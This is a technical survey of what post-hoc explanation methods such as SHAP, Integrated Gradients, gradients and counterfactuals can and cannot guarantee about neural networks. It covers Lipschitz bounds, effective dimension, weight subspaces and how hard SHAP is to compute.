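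SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Three methods that use only the model's behavior close to x sometimes did much better on the tabular data: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of x) and LIME (which fits a weighted sum to the outputs near x). On images, all five methods were comparable to guessing.

The tabular results are more worrying for SHAP and Integrated Gradients than the image results, because loan and medical decisions often use tabular data. The image results are harder to interpret because each test concerned a single pixel, and few people who look at an attribution for a photograph want to know what a 10% change in one pixel would do. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks for tabular data are often quite simple functions, which would explain why local slopes were informative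 there. All the networks were small by today's standards, and none processed text.

They also proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail on average, not only in the worst case. Consider the functions f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution. The true slope is na − 1, which is positive whenever a exceeds 1/n. Suppose the baseline has mean 0, and let m be its average value of Xⁿ, with m between 1/2 and 1. Then the attribution score is a(1 − m) − 1, which is positive only if a exceeds 1/(1 − m), which is greater than 2. For every a between 1/2 and 2, the function is therefore increasing at x = 1 but the score is negative. a falls in this range 28.6% of the time, so the score has the wrong sign at least that often. These functions are artificial, but they show that the methods can fail even on functions far too simple to meet the theorem's richness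 condition.

### When a gradient is enough

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a positive result for plain gradients. For any function with a slope at x, the gradient correctly indicates whether the output is sensitive to the feature within a small enough neighbourhood of x. But how small the neighbourhood must be depends on the function, so a user who doesn't know the function cannot know the required size.

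Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, found which kind of smoothness removes this difficulty. They start from a class of functions that represents what the user already knows, and from the network's output at x. An explanation counts as informative if it lets the user rule out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs. They regard this low bar as necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient.

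If the user knows only that the slope is limited, gradients fail even this test. A function can have a steep wiggle at x that is narrower than the gap to the nearest sampled input, so the slope at x gives no information about the function's value at that input. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients become informative if the rate at which the slope changes is limited too. For example, if the slope at x is 2 and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, the function must keep rising for a distance of at least 0.2. They also proved that gradients at any finite number of inputs do not help when the slope can change arbitrarily fast.

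A ReLU network does not meet this condition, because its slope jumps where two linear pieces meet. Within one piece, the gradient describes the network's behavior exactly. A user therefore needs to know how far x is from the nearest edge of its piece, or how small the jumps at the edges are. Counting the pieces does not provide this information, since a network with few pieces can still have an edge very close to x.

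For counterfactual explanations, a limited slope is enough. Such an explanation is an altered input that gets a different decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income. With no limit on the slope, it reveals the decision for that one input and nothing about inputs close to it. Günther and colleagues proved that it becomes informative for functions with a known Lipschitz constant if the user also learns the network's numerical output for the altered input. Suppose positive outputs mean approval, the output for the altered application is 0.3 and the Lipschitz constant is 2. Then every application within a distance of 0.15 is also approved.

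SHAP can also pass their test. It is informative for decision trees of limited depth, though not when depth is unlimited. It also passes in the one-dimensional illustration above, because the score rules out some functions once the user knows L, but the score still doesn't show whether the function rises or falls.

### Smoothing the network or the explanation

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, connect the sharp corner of ReLU to the grainy look of gradient explanations for images. They replaced ReLU with a version with a rounded corner and trained otherwise identical networks on clothing images and photographs. The more they rounded the corner, the less fine-grained noise the gradients contained. A developer can make this change before training, but they measured how gradients typically look and did not prove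 a limit on how fast the gradients change.

SmoothGrad smooths the explanation without changing the network. It averages the network's gradient over noisy copies of x, which gives the gradient of a different function F, whose value at x is the network's average output on those copies. F is smooth even if the network is not. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the slope of F is at most 0.4/σ and changes by at most 0.49/σ² per unit of distance. We therefore know that F meets the condition of Günther and colleagues without measuring the network. For example, if σ = 0.1 and F rises with slope 2 in some direction, it keeps rising in that direction for a distance of at least 0.04.

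This guarantee applies to F, not to the original network. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the difference between explanations of the network and those of its smoothed substitute, which they call the explanation gap. The gap disappears if the developer deploys F. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, call this randomised smoothing and note that its guarantees are only probabilistic. For large images, smoothing is also a drastic change. A typical input for an ImageNet classifier (ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs) has 150,528 numbers. Noise of 0.1 in each moves the image by a total distance of about 39, roughly a thousand times the guaranteed 0.04.

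### Advice that has to jump

People often want explanations to be smooth in another sense, so that two nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no attribution method is both robust and recourse sensitive for all functions. A method is robust if a small change in x never causes a large change in its scores. It is recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a change that the user can make and that would improve the decision.

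A one-feature example shows the conflict. Suppose the output is f(x) = x², the bank approves applications with an output of at least 1, and an applicant can change x by at most 1. Someone at x = 0.1 can reach 1 but not −1, so the score has to be positive. Someone at x = −0.1 can reach −1 but not 1, so the score has to be negative. The same reasoning applies to points closer to 0, so a score that changes without jumps must be zero at x = 0. An applicant there could succeed by moving either way, but a score of zero doesn't indicate either direction.

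Smoothness of the network does not prevent the problem here, because x² is infinitely differentiable. A function that always increases with x would avoid the problem in this example. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad. They also discuss ways around the theorem, such as letting a method return several sets of scores, so that it could report both directions at x = 0.

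### How steep trained networks are

Some positive results do depend on the Lipschitz constant, including the query method and the counterfactual explanations. Using them requires an upper bound on the actual network's constant. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so researchers estimate bounds instead. They get an upper bound by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and a lower bound by taking the steepest slope found at any sampled input.

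Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed both bounds for ordinary image classifiers. For ResNet50, a widely used network, on a sample of 200,000 ImageNet photographs, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower one. Even before training, the upper bound was around 10²⁷, which is too large for a user to conclude anything from it.

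Their evidence suggests that the true maximum slope near ordinary data is close to the lower bound. They trained one network on inputs with only two features, so they could check the whole input region densely. The lower bound was 136, the upper bound was 389, and the steepest slope among a million points was 144. For a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and blended them with each other. The blends had steeper slopes than ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. These results support using local slopes to describe typical behaviour, but not to guarantee behaviour on unusual inputs, because a steep region that no sample reached would leave the lower bound unchanged.

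Training also made these networks steeper. Between the random start and the end of training, the lower bound grew 63-fold in a small network with layers of 256 units and 40-fold in one with layers of 65,536 units. A preference for short descriptions is therefore not the same as a preference for smooth functions. As Khromov and Singh widened their networks, however, the slopes rose only until the network was just large enough to fit its training data, and then fell.

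Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a network's answer, are the best-known sign that a trained classifier's output can change quickly in some directions, even close to ordinary inputs. When Khromov and Singh added such inputs to their samples, however, the lower bound rose only marginally. In the two-feature network, the slope was steepest near the boundary between classes, and many training examples already lay close to it.

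### Networks with a built-in bound

A developer can design a network to have a small constant, which provides a certificate that small changes to the input won't alter the decision. If the sign of f(x) decides the class and the slope is at most K, then no change to x smaller than |f(x)|/K can alter the class. For example, if the output is 0.5 and K = 1, any change of total size below 0.5 leaves the class the same.

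Until recently this was practical only for small networks and small images. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) first extended fast certificates of this kind to ImageNet. Most systems had at most 32 million parameters when Hu and colleagues built their LipNeXt networks, which have between one and two billion. These networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 because their weight matrices rotate the data without stretching it. They certify more ImageNet photographs than earlier networks with such a bound, by up to 8% for changes of total size 1. Large image classifiers can therefore have a useful bound on their slope.

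Such a bound does not make SHAP or Integrated Gradients reliable, because the ambiguous range of scores shrinks as L does. It does support certificates, counterfactual explanations and the query method. The bound does not describe networks trained in the ordinary way, because the classifiers that have it were specially designed to be smooth.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant reduces accuracy much more in language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted 21% of the tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to loosen the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to rule anything out.

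That figure is an upper bound, and the model behaved much more mildly in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two small image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy on adversarially altered images. Limiting the weights seems to make networks behave more mildly even when the provable bound is loose.

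### What exists for language models

An ordinary transformer can have a finite Lipschitz constant only if its inputs are confined to a limited region. The reason is self-attention, a step in which each token gathers information from the others with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the bound on this step's Lipschitz constant grows with the length of the text and the size of the inputs.

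The measurements on language models concern single components. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) reports local slopes for individual attention layers of two older models, BERT and GPT-2, on passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) includes a larger model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, but reports slopes for softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into weights. The steepest measured slope was 0.4995 for Qwen3 and 0.4999 for GPT-2, just under the theoretical limit of 1/2. But that limit applies to softmax in any network, trained or not, and the model's other steps can still amplify differences.

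None of these figures is a Lipschitz constant for a whole large language model. Khromov and Singh list language as future work, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models out of their theorems.

It is unclear what such a constant should measure for text, which cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring the largest shift in the model's output distribution that one minimal edit can cause. Limiting this shift for every text would guarantee robustness, but robustness across most texts implies only that the shift is small on average. A small limit for every text would also be undesirable, because deleting "not" takes only a few such edits and should change the answer.

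## Predicting a network at untried inputs: effective dimension

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its output for an untried input. Geirhos and colleagues apply this test to feature visualisation. The user gets the two images to which a unit responds most and least strongly, and its response to each, and has to predict its response to any other image. This is impossible without knowing more about the unit, so they ask how much extra knowledge would be enough.

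### Two known points

They examined ten classes of function. In the table, an affine function is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, and a convex function has a graph that never bends downwards.

| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict every response to within a chosen error? | Can the user tell whether a response is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
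| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network that minimises training error | No | No |
| Its Lipschitz constant | No | Only if the constant is small |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
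| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Most of the negative answers follow from one pair of functions. Suppose the unit has a single input x between 0 and 1, and its response ranges from a minimum of 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The response could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise linearly to 1, or it could rise linearly to 1 by x = 0.5 and stay there. At x = 0.5 the first function equals 0 and the second equals 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. Both functions are piecewise affine and never decrease, and a ReLU network can compute either.

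Convexity rules out the early climb but still allows a straight line from 0 to 1. At x = 0.5 the line and the late climb differ by 0.5, so even a guess halfway between them can be off by a quarter of the range. Two points determine an affine function of one input, but not of two. For example, if the minimum is 0 at (0, 1) and the maximum is 1 at (1, 0), the function could be x₁ or 1 − x₂, which equal 1 and 0 at (1, 1).

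A known Lipschitz constant L helps only if it tightly restricts the function. In the one-input example, the function must be a straight line if L = 1. If L = 1.5, its value at the midpoint can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and if L = 2, the original pair is possible again.

The networks that minimise training error form a much wider class than the networks that gradient descent finds. A network belongs to the wider class if, for some data distribution, no other function has a lower average error. To build such a distribution for a function f, Geirhos and colleagues draw x at random and label it 1 with probability f(x) and 0 otherwise. On these data, f has the lowest possible average error. This works for any function with outputs between 0 and 1, so the condition, which does not involve gradient descent or require realistic data, excludes almost nothing.

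Researchers don't yet know how often gradient descent on real data produces such functions. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for gradient descent to learn. But finding out how likely they are would require a detailed understanding of which networks training produces.

Some evidence suggests that real units are easier to predict than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues discuss experiments by Borowski and others in which people saw visualisations of a unit and then chose which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did better than chance, but the task was easier because one photograph produced an extremely high response and the other an extremely low one. For 84 units of the image classifier Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues compared such scores with how much the gradient changed direction during the first steps of the search for a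 visualisation. People did somewhat better on units whose gradient changed direction less, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A measure of how far the whole search strayed from a straight line showed no relation to the scores.

The mismatch between visualisations and photographs in the unaltered Inception-V1 is less encouraging. Geirhos and colleagues measured it by comparing the activations that different images cause in each layer. A visualisation and a photograph of the same class caused clearly more similar activations than photographs of two different classes did, but only in the last third of the network.

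Visualisations look unlike any photograph, which might explain the low similarity. To test this, the researchers used photographs of objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Two such photographs of the same kind of object still caused more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. An unfamiliar subject therefore doesn't fully explain the result. Someone can also deliberately manipulate a network so that its visualisations show almost anything while its answers on ordinary photographs hardly change.

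### As many queries as the user wants

Two points are very little information, so suppose the user can query the network at any inputs. Let f be the network's function, with d inputs each between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any one coordinate. The user wants to predict f everywhere to within ε.

Each query determines the output to within ε for all inputs up to a distance of ε/L away. These inputs fill a cube with sides of length 2ε/L. To cover the whole input space, the user needs about

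(L / 2ε)^d

cubes, with one query at the centre of each.

No other choice of queries does better in the worst case. Suppose the network returns 0 for every query. If some input is farther than ε/L from every query, the network's output there could be slightly more than ε or slightly less than −ε, and no prediction is within ε of both. The cubes therefore have to cover every input, and their total volume is large enough only if there are at least (L/2ε)^d of them.

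With L = 1 and ε = 0.1 the formula gives 5^d:

| Number of inputs | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 125 |
| 10 | 9.8 million |
| 100 | about 10⁷⁰ |

For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, the count itself has more than 105,000 digits.

Making the network smoother does not solve this problem. Halving L reduces the number of queries for 100 inputs from about 10⁷⁰ to about 10⁴⁰, which is still far too many. If only three of the 100 inputs matter and the user knows which ones, 125 queries are enough. The exponent is also 3 if the output depends only on three known combinations of the inputs, so that f(x) = g(Ux), where U reduces the d inputs to k = 3 numbers. The base may be larger in this case, because a combination of many inputs can vary over a wider range than a single input.

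Researchers have reported low dimensions for the inputs to which a network responds, for its activations and for its weights. Only a low dimension of the inputs reduces the exponent in this formula.

### Directions in the inputs

An investigator can look for the relevant combinations with gradients. If f(x) = g(Ux), then moving x in a direction that leaves Ux unchanged also leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Every gradient is therefore a linear combination of the k rows of U, and k linearly independent gradients are enough to recover all the relevant directions. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists several names for functions of this kind, including low-rank and multi-index functions.

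This can save an enormous number of queries. Estimating one gradient from outputs alone takes d + 1 queries, or 150,529 for the photograph. If the function depends on three combinations, about 450,000 queries can find them, and the remaining queries only need to cover a small grid over those combinations. An investigator who has the weights can compute each gradient directly.

The usual tool is the average gradient outer product, a d × d matrix:

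M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ over the data

For any unit vector v, the number vᵀMv is the average squared slope of f along v. For example, every gradient of f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)² is a multiple of (1, 1), so the average squared slope along the perpendicular direction (1, −1) is zero. The function therefore has an effective dimension of 1 even though it has two inputs.

M is closely related to the weights of trained networks. If W is the weight matrix of the first layer, WᵀW describes how strongly that layer amplifies each direction of the input. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports correlations above 0.97 between WᵀW and M for fully connected networks on various classification tasks. The networks had learned to amplify the input directions that affect their outputs. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that each layer's WᵀW is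 proportional to a power of M, with M computed for that layer's inputs. Theorists have proved a version of it for two-layer linear networks with balanced random initialisation and an idealised form of gradient descent.

According to *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024), the matrix M of a learned predictor resembles that of the target function after surprisingly few examples. A predictor trained on a task that depends on few combinations of inputs should then show the same structure. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that the relevant directions can be recovered from data for multi-index functions, but the proof covers kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to the training examples, and not neural networks.

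None of these results shows that the number of relevant directions is small. WᵀW and M could have a correlation of 0.97 whether the network responds to five directions or five hundred. The results also don't include a count for a large language model. If a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, it represents a text of 1,000 tokens by about four million, and any of the tokens might matter.

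M is also an average over the data. If the output has a slope of 10 along some direction at one input in a million and zero slope at the rest, that direction's average squared slope is only 0.0001, and an investigator would probably discard it. Even if 1,000 sampled gradients all lie exactly in the span of the same three directions, a fourth direction may matter at an input that wasn't sampled. To rule this out, the investigator needs to know that the function has effective dimension 3 everywhere.

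### Directions in the activations

Much more data exists on activations, including those of language models. Researchers usually run a model on thousands of texts, record the activations at one layer, and treat each text's activations as a point. They estimate the intrinsic dimension of the resulting cloud of points. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even though it extends in three dimensions.

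TwoNN, a popular estimator, estimates dimension from the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. For points scattered along a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions it is typically only 3.5% farther away, because volume grows very quickly with distance.

The estimates are low. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values between 5 and 38 for open-weight models whose layers have 768 to 4,096 units. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the estimate for each of six models rises in the early layers, peaks at about 19 to 22 (1–3% of the width), and falls towards the output.

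Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, instead studied the cloud formed by the tokens of a single prompt. Shuffling the tokens raised the estimated dimension, and prompts whose next tokens were harder to predict had higher estimates. They also trained a simple classifier on the estimates from all layers to separate malicious from benign prompts before the model had written anything, so the estimate is useful even if it is unclear what it measures.

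*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that the common estimators do not measure intrinsic dimension. Their estimates are too low when the true dimension is high, and the error grows rapidly with the dimension. Researchers knew the estimates could be too low but often assumed that comparisons between layers were still meaningful.

Schulte and Rügamer prove that this assumption is wrong too. A map with a finite Lipschitz constant can stretch or flatten a sheet, but it cannot turn the sheet into a solid block. Almost all network layers are such maps, so the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. But the estimates rise in the early layers in almost all the studies Schulte and Rügamer reviewed, and in their own tests of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text.

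For language models, the true dimension is zero, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of a given length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. But the formal definition depends on arbitrarily small distances, while a prediction to within ε depends on the shape of the cloud at some finite scale. A finite cloud could still look 20-dimensional at that scale, but the estimators do not establish that it does.

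Schulte and Rügamer also investigated why the estimates rise. In the early layers, the representations of different prompts move apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. This moves the ratios between these distances towards 1, which raises the estimated dimension. The estimates closely follow an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions, so they may reflect the number of high-variance directions rather than the dimension of a curved surface.

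Even if the value of 20 is correct, that is too many dimensions to search exhaustively. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, a 20-dimensional cube needs 5²⁰ queries, or about 95 trillion.

A low activation dimension also does not imply a low input dimension. Suppose a network reduces 100 inputs to one number h(x) and computes its answer from h(x) alone. The activations at that point have dimension 1. But h may depend on all 100 inputs, so predicting the network from its inputs may still take 10⁷⁰ queries. The investigator does gain a simple account of the layers after h. Moreover, the clouds in these studies come from ordinary texts, and an unusual text may produce activations far outside them.

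### Directions in the weights

Some of the most striking numbers concern fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a new task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted this training to a few random directions:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ contains the existing model's weights, P is a fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only z, a short list of numbers. With 200 such numbers, RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, reached 90% of its usual performance at recognising paraphrases. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers.

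Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, looked for directions that many models share. They collected 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, each a small set of weight changes for one task. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions captured most of the variation between the adapters. They then found 16 directions per layer from about 500 vision transformers and rebuilt five others using only these. The rebuilt models averaged 87.8% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the originals.

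They also trained a vision transformer on new tasks by adjusting 10,000 coefficients instead of all 86 million weights. This reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 90.1% on the CIFAR-100 photographs, and from 98.8% to 90.1% on a collection of flowers. The remaining directions evidently matter more for some tasks than for others.

The collection's 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B were fine-tuned from shared starting weights, so networks trained separately are a harder test. For nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from scratch on different data, the shared directions preserved an average accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original networks. Kaushik and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, enough models give a reliable estimate of a shared subspace. They note that the result does not prove that a small shared subspace exists, which is an empirical question.

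The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how many directions of the weights matter in a single trained network. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss (the error that training reduces) is at most c above the minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) explains that V(c) shrinks roughly like c^λ as c goes to zero.

For instance, a network with two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂² has a disc of good settings with area πc, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the good settings form a strip of width 2√c, so λ = 1/2. The second weight has no effect on the loss, so it adds nothing to λ. When all N weights matter as they do in the first example, λ is N/2, and *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that it can be smaller for other models. Twice λ therefore serves as an effective number of weights.

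In the theory of Bayesian learning, λ takes the place of the number of weights in the formula for a model's error on new data. Earlier work showed how to estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) applies this method to larger networks and compares the estimates with known values. But λ depends on the average loss, so at any practical value of c, a weight direction that changes the output on one input in a billion hardly affects the estimate.

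### Few weights can respond to many inputs

The function f(x) = a · h(x) has one adjustable weight, a, and h is a fixed, complicated function of 100 inputs. Training can move f along only one direction in the space of weights, but every function it can reach depends on all 100 inputs, unless a is 0. An investigator who knows h can find a with one query, at an input where h is not 0. Without knowledge of h, the fact that there is only one weight doesn't help.

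Similarly, the 200 numbers that adapt RoBERTa in fine-tuning specify how the new model differs from the old one, which still has hundreds of millions of weights. A small z might allow a short explanation of what changed if somebody already had a complete explanation of the old model, but it does not provide that explanation.

A function can also have many weights and few inputs. A polynomial of degree 99 in a single input has 100 coefficients, all of which may matter, but its effective input dimension is 1. The number of directions in the weights therefore doesn't determine whether a function has the property that the query bound requires.

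### Training confined to a few directions

A low-dimensional pattern in the weights can also mislead researchers about training. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018) reported that the gradient soon lies mostly in the few directions where the loss has the highest curvature. These directions change slowly, which suggested that learning might happen almost entirely within them. *Gradient Descent for Low-Rank Functions* (2022) describes a similar pattern in a digit classifier with 623,290 weights, where about ten directions accounted for most of the size of the gradients near the trained network.

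Learning does not seem to happen in the steep directions. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that, after a period of ordinary training, updates restricted to those directions stopped reducing the loss, while updates restricted to all the other directions reduced it as well as ordinary training did. Restricting updates to the other directions is less reliable from a fresh start, where large steps often made training unstable.

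A valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor helps explain this. Random batches of data keep pushing the weights slightly up the walls, so most of the gradient points back down towards the floor. Progress comes from the much smaller part that points along the valley. Following only the larger part would move the weights back and forth between the walls, but not along the floor. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* concludes that the steep directions are important for explaining how the curvature changes during training, but that most of the loss reduction happens in other directions.

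Training can succeed in other small subspaces. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examines how a small change in the starting weights affects the final ones. Training shrinks the change in some directions, amplifies it in others and leaves it almost the same in the rest, which the paper calls the bulk. The network trained effectively when restricted to about 300 of the directions where changes shrink, or about 1,000 of those where they grow, but it needed around 4,000 directions in the bulk.

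Changing the weights along bulk directions hardly changed the network's outputs on inputs like the training data, which makes the bulk look like something an explanation could leave out. But the same changes did affect outputs on inputs far from the training data, where a guarantee would be most useful.

### Bounding the discarded detail

An explanation that uses few directions comes with a guarantee only if we can bound the effect of the directions it leaves out. Smoothness gives one such bound. If the explanation drops part of a layer's activations, the dropped part has size at most r, and the later layers have Lipschitz constant L, then the output changes by at most L · r. But for ordinary networks, the provable values of L are far too large for this bound to be useful.

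Greenspan and colleagues hope to get better limits by adapting renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe large systems without tracking every particle. To describe a magnet, for example, a physicist can replace each small block of atoms with a single average, then adjust the strength of the interactions between blocks so the new description predicts the same large-scale measurements. Repeating these steps shows which quantities become more important at larger scales and which fade.

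For a neural network, the method would start from a set of features, such as directions in the activations, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, and an output to preserve within a stated error. It should return a smaller set of features, rank them by relevance, and limit the influence of everything it discarded. Greenspan and colleagues use the term "separation of scales" for the property that makes this possible.

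Ideally, they would like a strict limit on how much any possible change in the fine features could change the output. They consider a probabilistic guarantee reasonably achievable, in which the fine features are unlikely to change the output much, given the coarse ones. This weaker guarantee doesn't rule out rare behaviour. If the fine features change the output by less than ε on all but one input in a million, a backdoor whose trigger appears in one input in a billion is still possible.

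They have not yet proved either version for a realistic trained network. Their paper is a research agenda, and they expect rigorous results first in toy models and under restricted conditions. One open question is which scale to use. Diffusion models, which generate images, have a natural candidate because they learn to remove noise step by step, from coarse shapes to fine texture. Language models have several candidates, such as the length of text over which a feature stays relevant or the variance of a direction in the activations, and these may disagree.

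Another difficulty is locality. Physicists often rely on particles interacting mainly with their neighbours, which limits how far a small disturbance can spread. But in a transformer, attention lets a token affect another thousands of positions away in a single step. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what "nearby" should mean in a network.

In physics, some quantities also shrink at every step of renormalisation yet have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. Physicists call them dangerously irrelevant. A network might similarly have features that vary little and matter little on ordinary inputs but have a large effect on the output that the user cares about.

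Greenspan and colleagues plan to start with artificial data whose hierarchy of coarse and fine features is known, and to build a tool for real models later. Researchers could test such a tool by disturbing the discarded directions and measuring whether the output changes by more than ε. If it did, the claimed limit would be wrong. Otherwise, the test would show only that the limit holds for the disturbances tried.

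## Joint effects of many inputs: sparse, low-degree structure

A function of many inputs can be easy to explain if few of its inputs act together. Suppose a user wants to know how the words of a 100-word text jointly produced a model's answer, so they mask some of the words and run the model again. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to choose which words to keep. As with the sealed box of 20 inputs, far fewer runs might be enough if most words act alone and the rest act in a few small groups.

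### Exact scores require counting

For 100 features, each SHAP score is an average of 2⁹⁹ terms, one for each choice of which other features to switch. Even where the scores would not mislead, they may take too long to compute. An algorithm can avoid listing the terms when the model is a weighted sum. But Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that for many common models no efficient algorithm exists, under standard assumptions about computation.

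Exact SHAP scores are hard to compute because of completeness, which means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output. Suppose a network takes n yes/no inputs and outputs 1 if they satisfy a logical formula and 0 otherwise. Its average output over random inputs is the share of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations that satisfy the formula, so anyone with exact SHAP scores could work out how many do. Counting problems of this kind make up the class #P, and a problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as all of them. Even deciding whether the count is zero is NP-hard for general formulas.

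Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved the converse for independent features: whoever can compute averages efficiently can compute SHAP scores efficiently. For yes/no features, let vₖ be the sum, over all sets of k features, of the average output when those features are fixed at their values in x. Then

v₀ + v₁z + v₂z² + … + vₙzⁿ = (1 + z)ⁿ · E_z f

where E_z f is the average output after raising each feature's probability of matching x from p to (p + z)/(1 + z). Computing this average for n + 1 values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine every vₖ. Repeating the calculation with one feature fixed at each of its two values gives that feature's score.

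With independent features, SHAP values are easy to compute exactly when the model's average output is. That average is easy to compute for weighted sums, decision trees and sums of trees. It is #P-hard for logistic regression, even though logistic regression only applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum. A single sigmoid unit is a logistic regression, so sigmoid networks as a class are at least as hard. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) adds hardness results for ReLU networks, recurrent networks and classifiers made of many trees.

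Van den Broeck and colleagues studied the original version of SHAP, which averages over the unknown features given the known ones. They showed that for some simple distributions with dependent features, computing these scores is NP-hard even if the function just returns one of its inputs. Restricting the network cannot remove this difficulty, but changing the definition of the score can.

All these theorems concern exact scores, so the hardness theorem doesn't rule out accurate estimates for single features. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, averaging a feature's effect over 10,000 random orders of switching estimates its score with a standard error of at most 0.01, whatever the network. *Verified SHAP* (2026) seeks provable rather than statistical bounds on the exact scores. Sampling helps less with interactions because there are so many candidates. With 100 features, there are about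 79 million subsets of up to five.

### Models built to be easy

An additive model has the form

f(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + βₙfₙ(xₙ)

where each component fᵢ depends on one input and can be any curve, even a small neural network. By linearity, the SHAP score of input i is βᵢ times the difference between fᵢ(xᵢ) and the average of fᵢ. If each input has only a few possible values, computing that average takes a few evaluations.

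Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, showed that this advantage can disappear when inputs have many possible values or when the model outputs a yes/no decision instead of a number. An input with q binary digits has 2^q possible values, and averaging even a one-input neural network over them is #P-hard in general. A yes/no decision depends on whether the sum passes a threshold, so the inputs no longer contribute separately, and SHAP becomes #P-hard even when each input has only a few values. In that case, rounding the model's coefficients to low precision can make the computation feasible again, because the sum then takes few distinct values and an algorithm can tally them.

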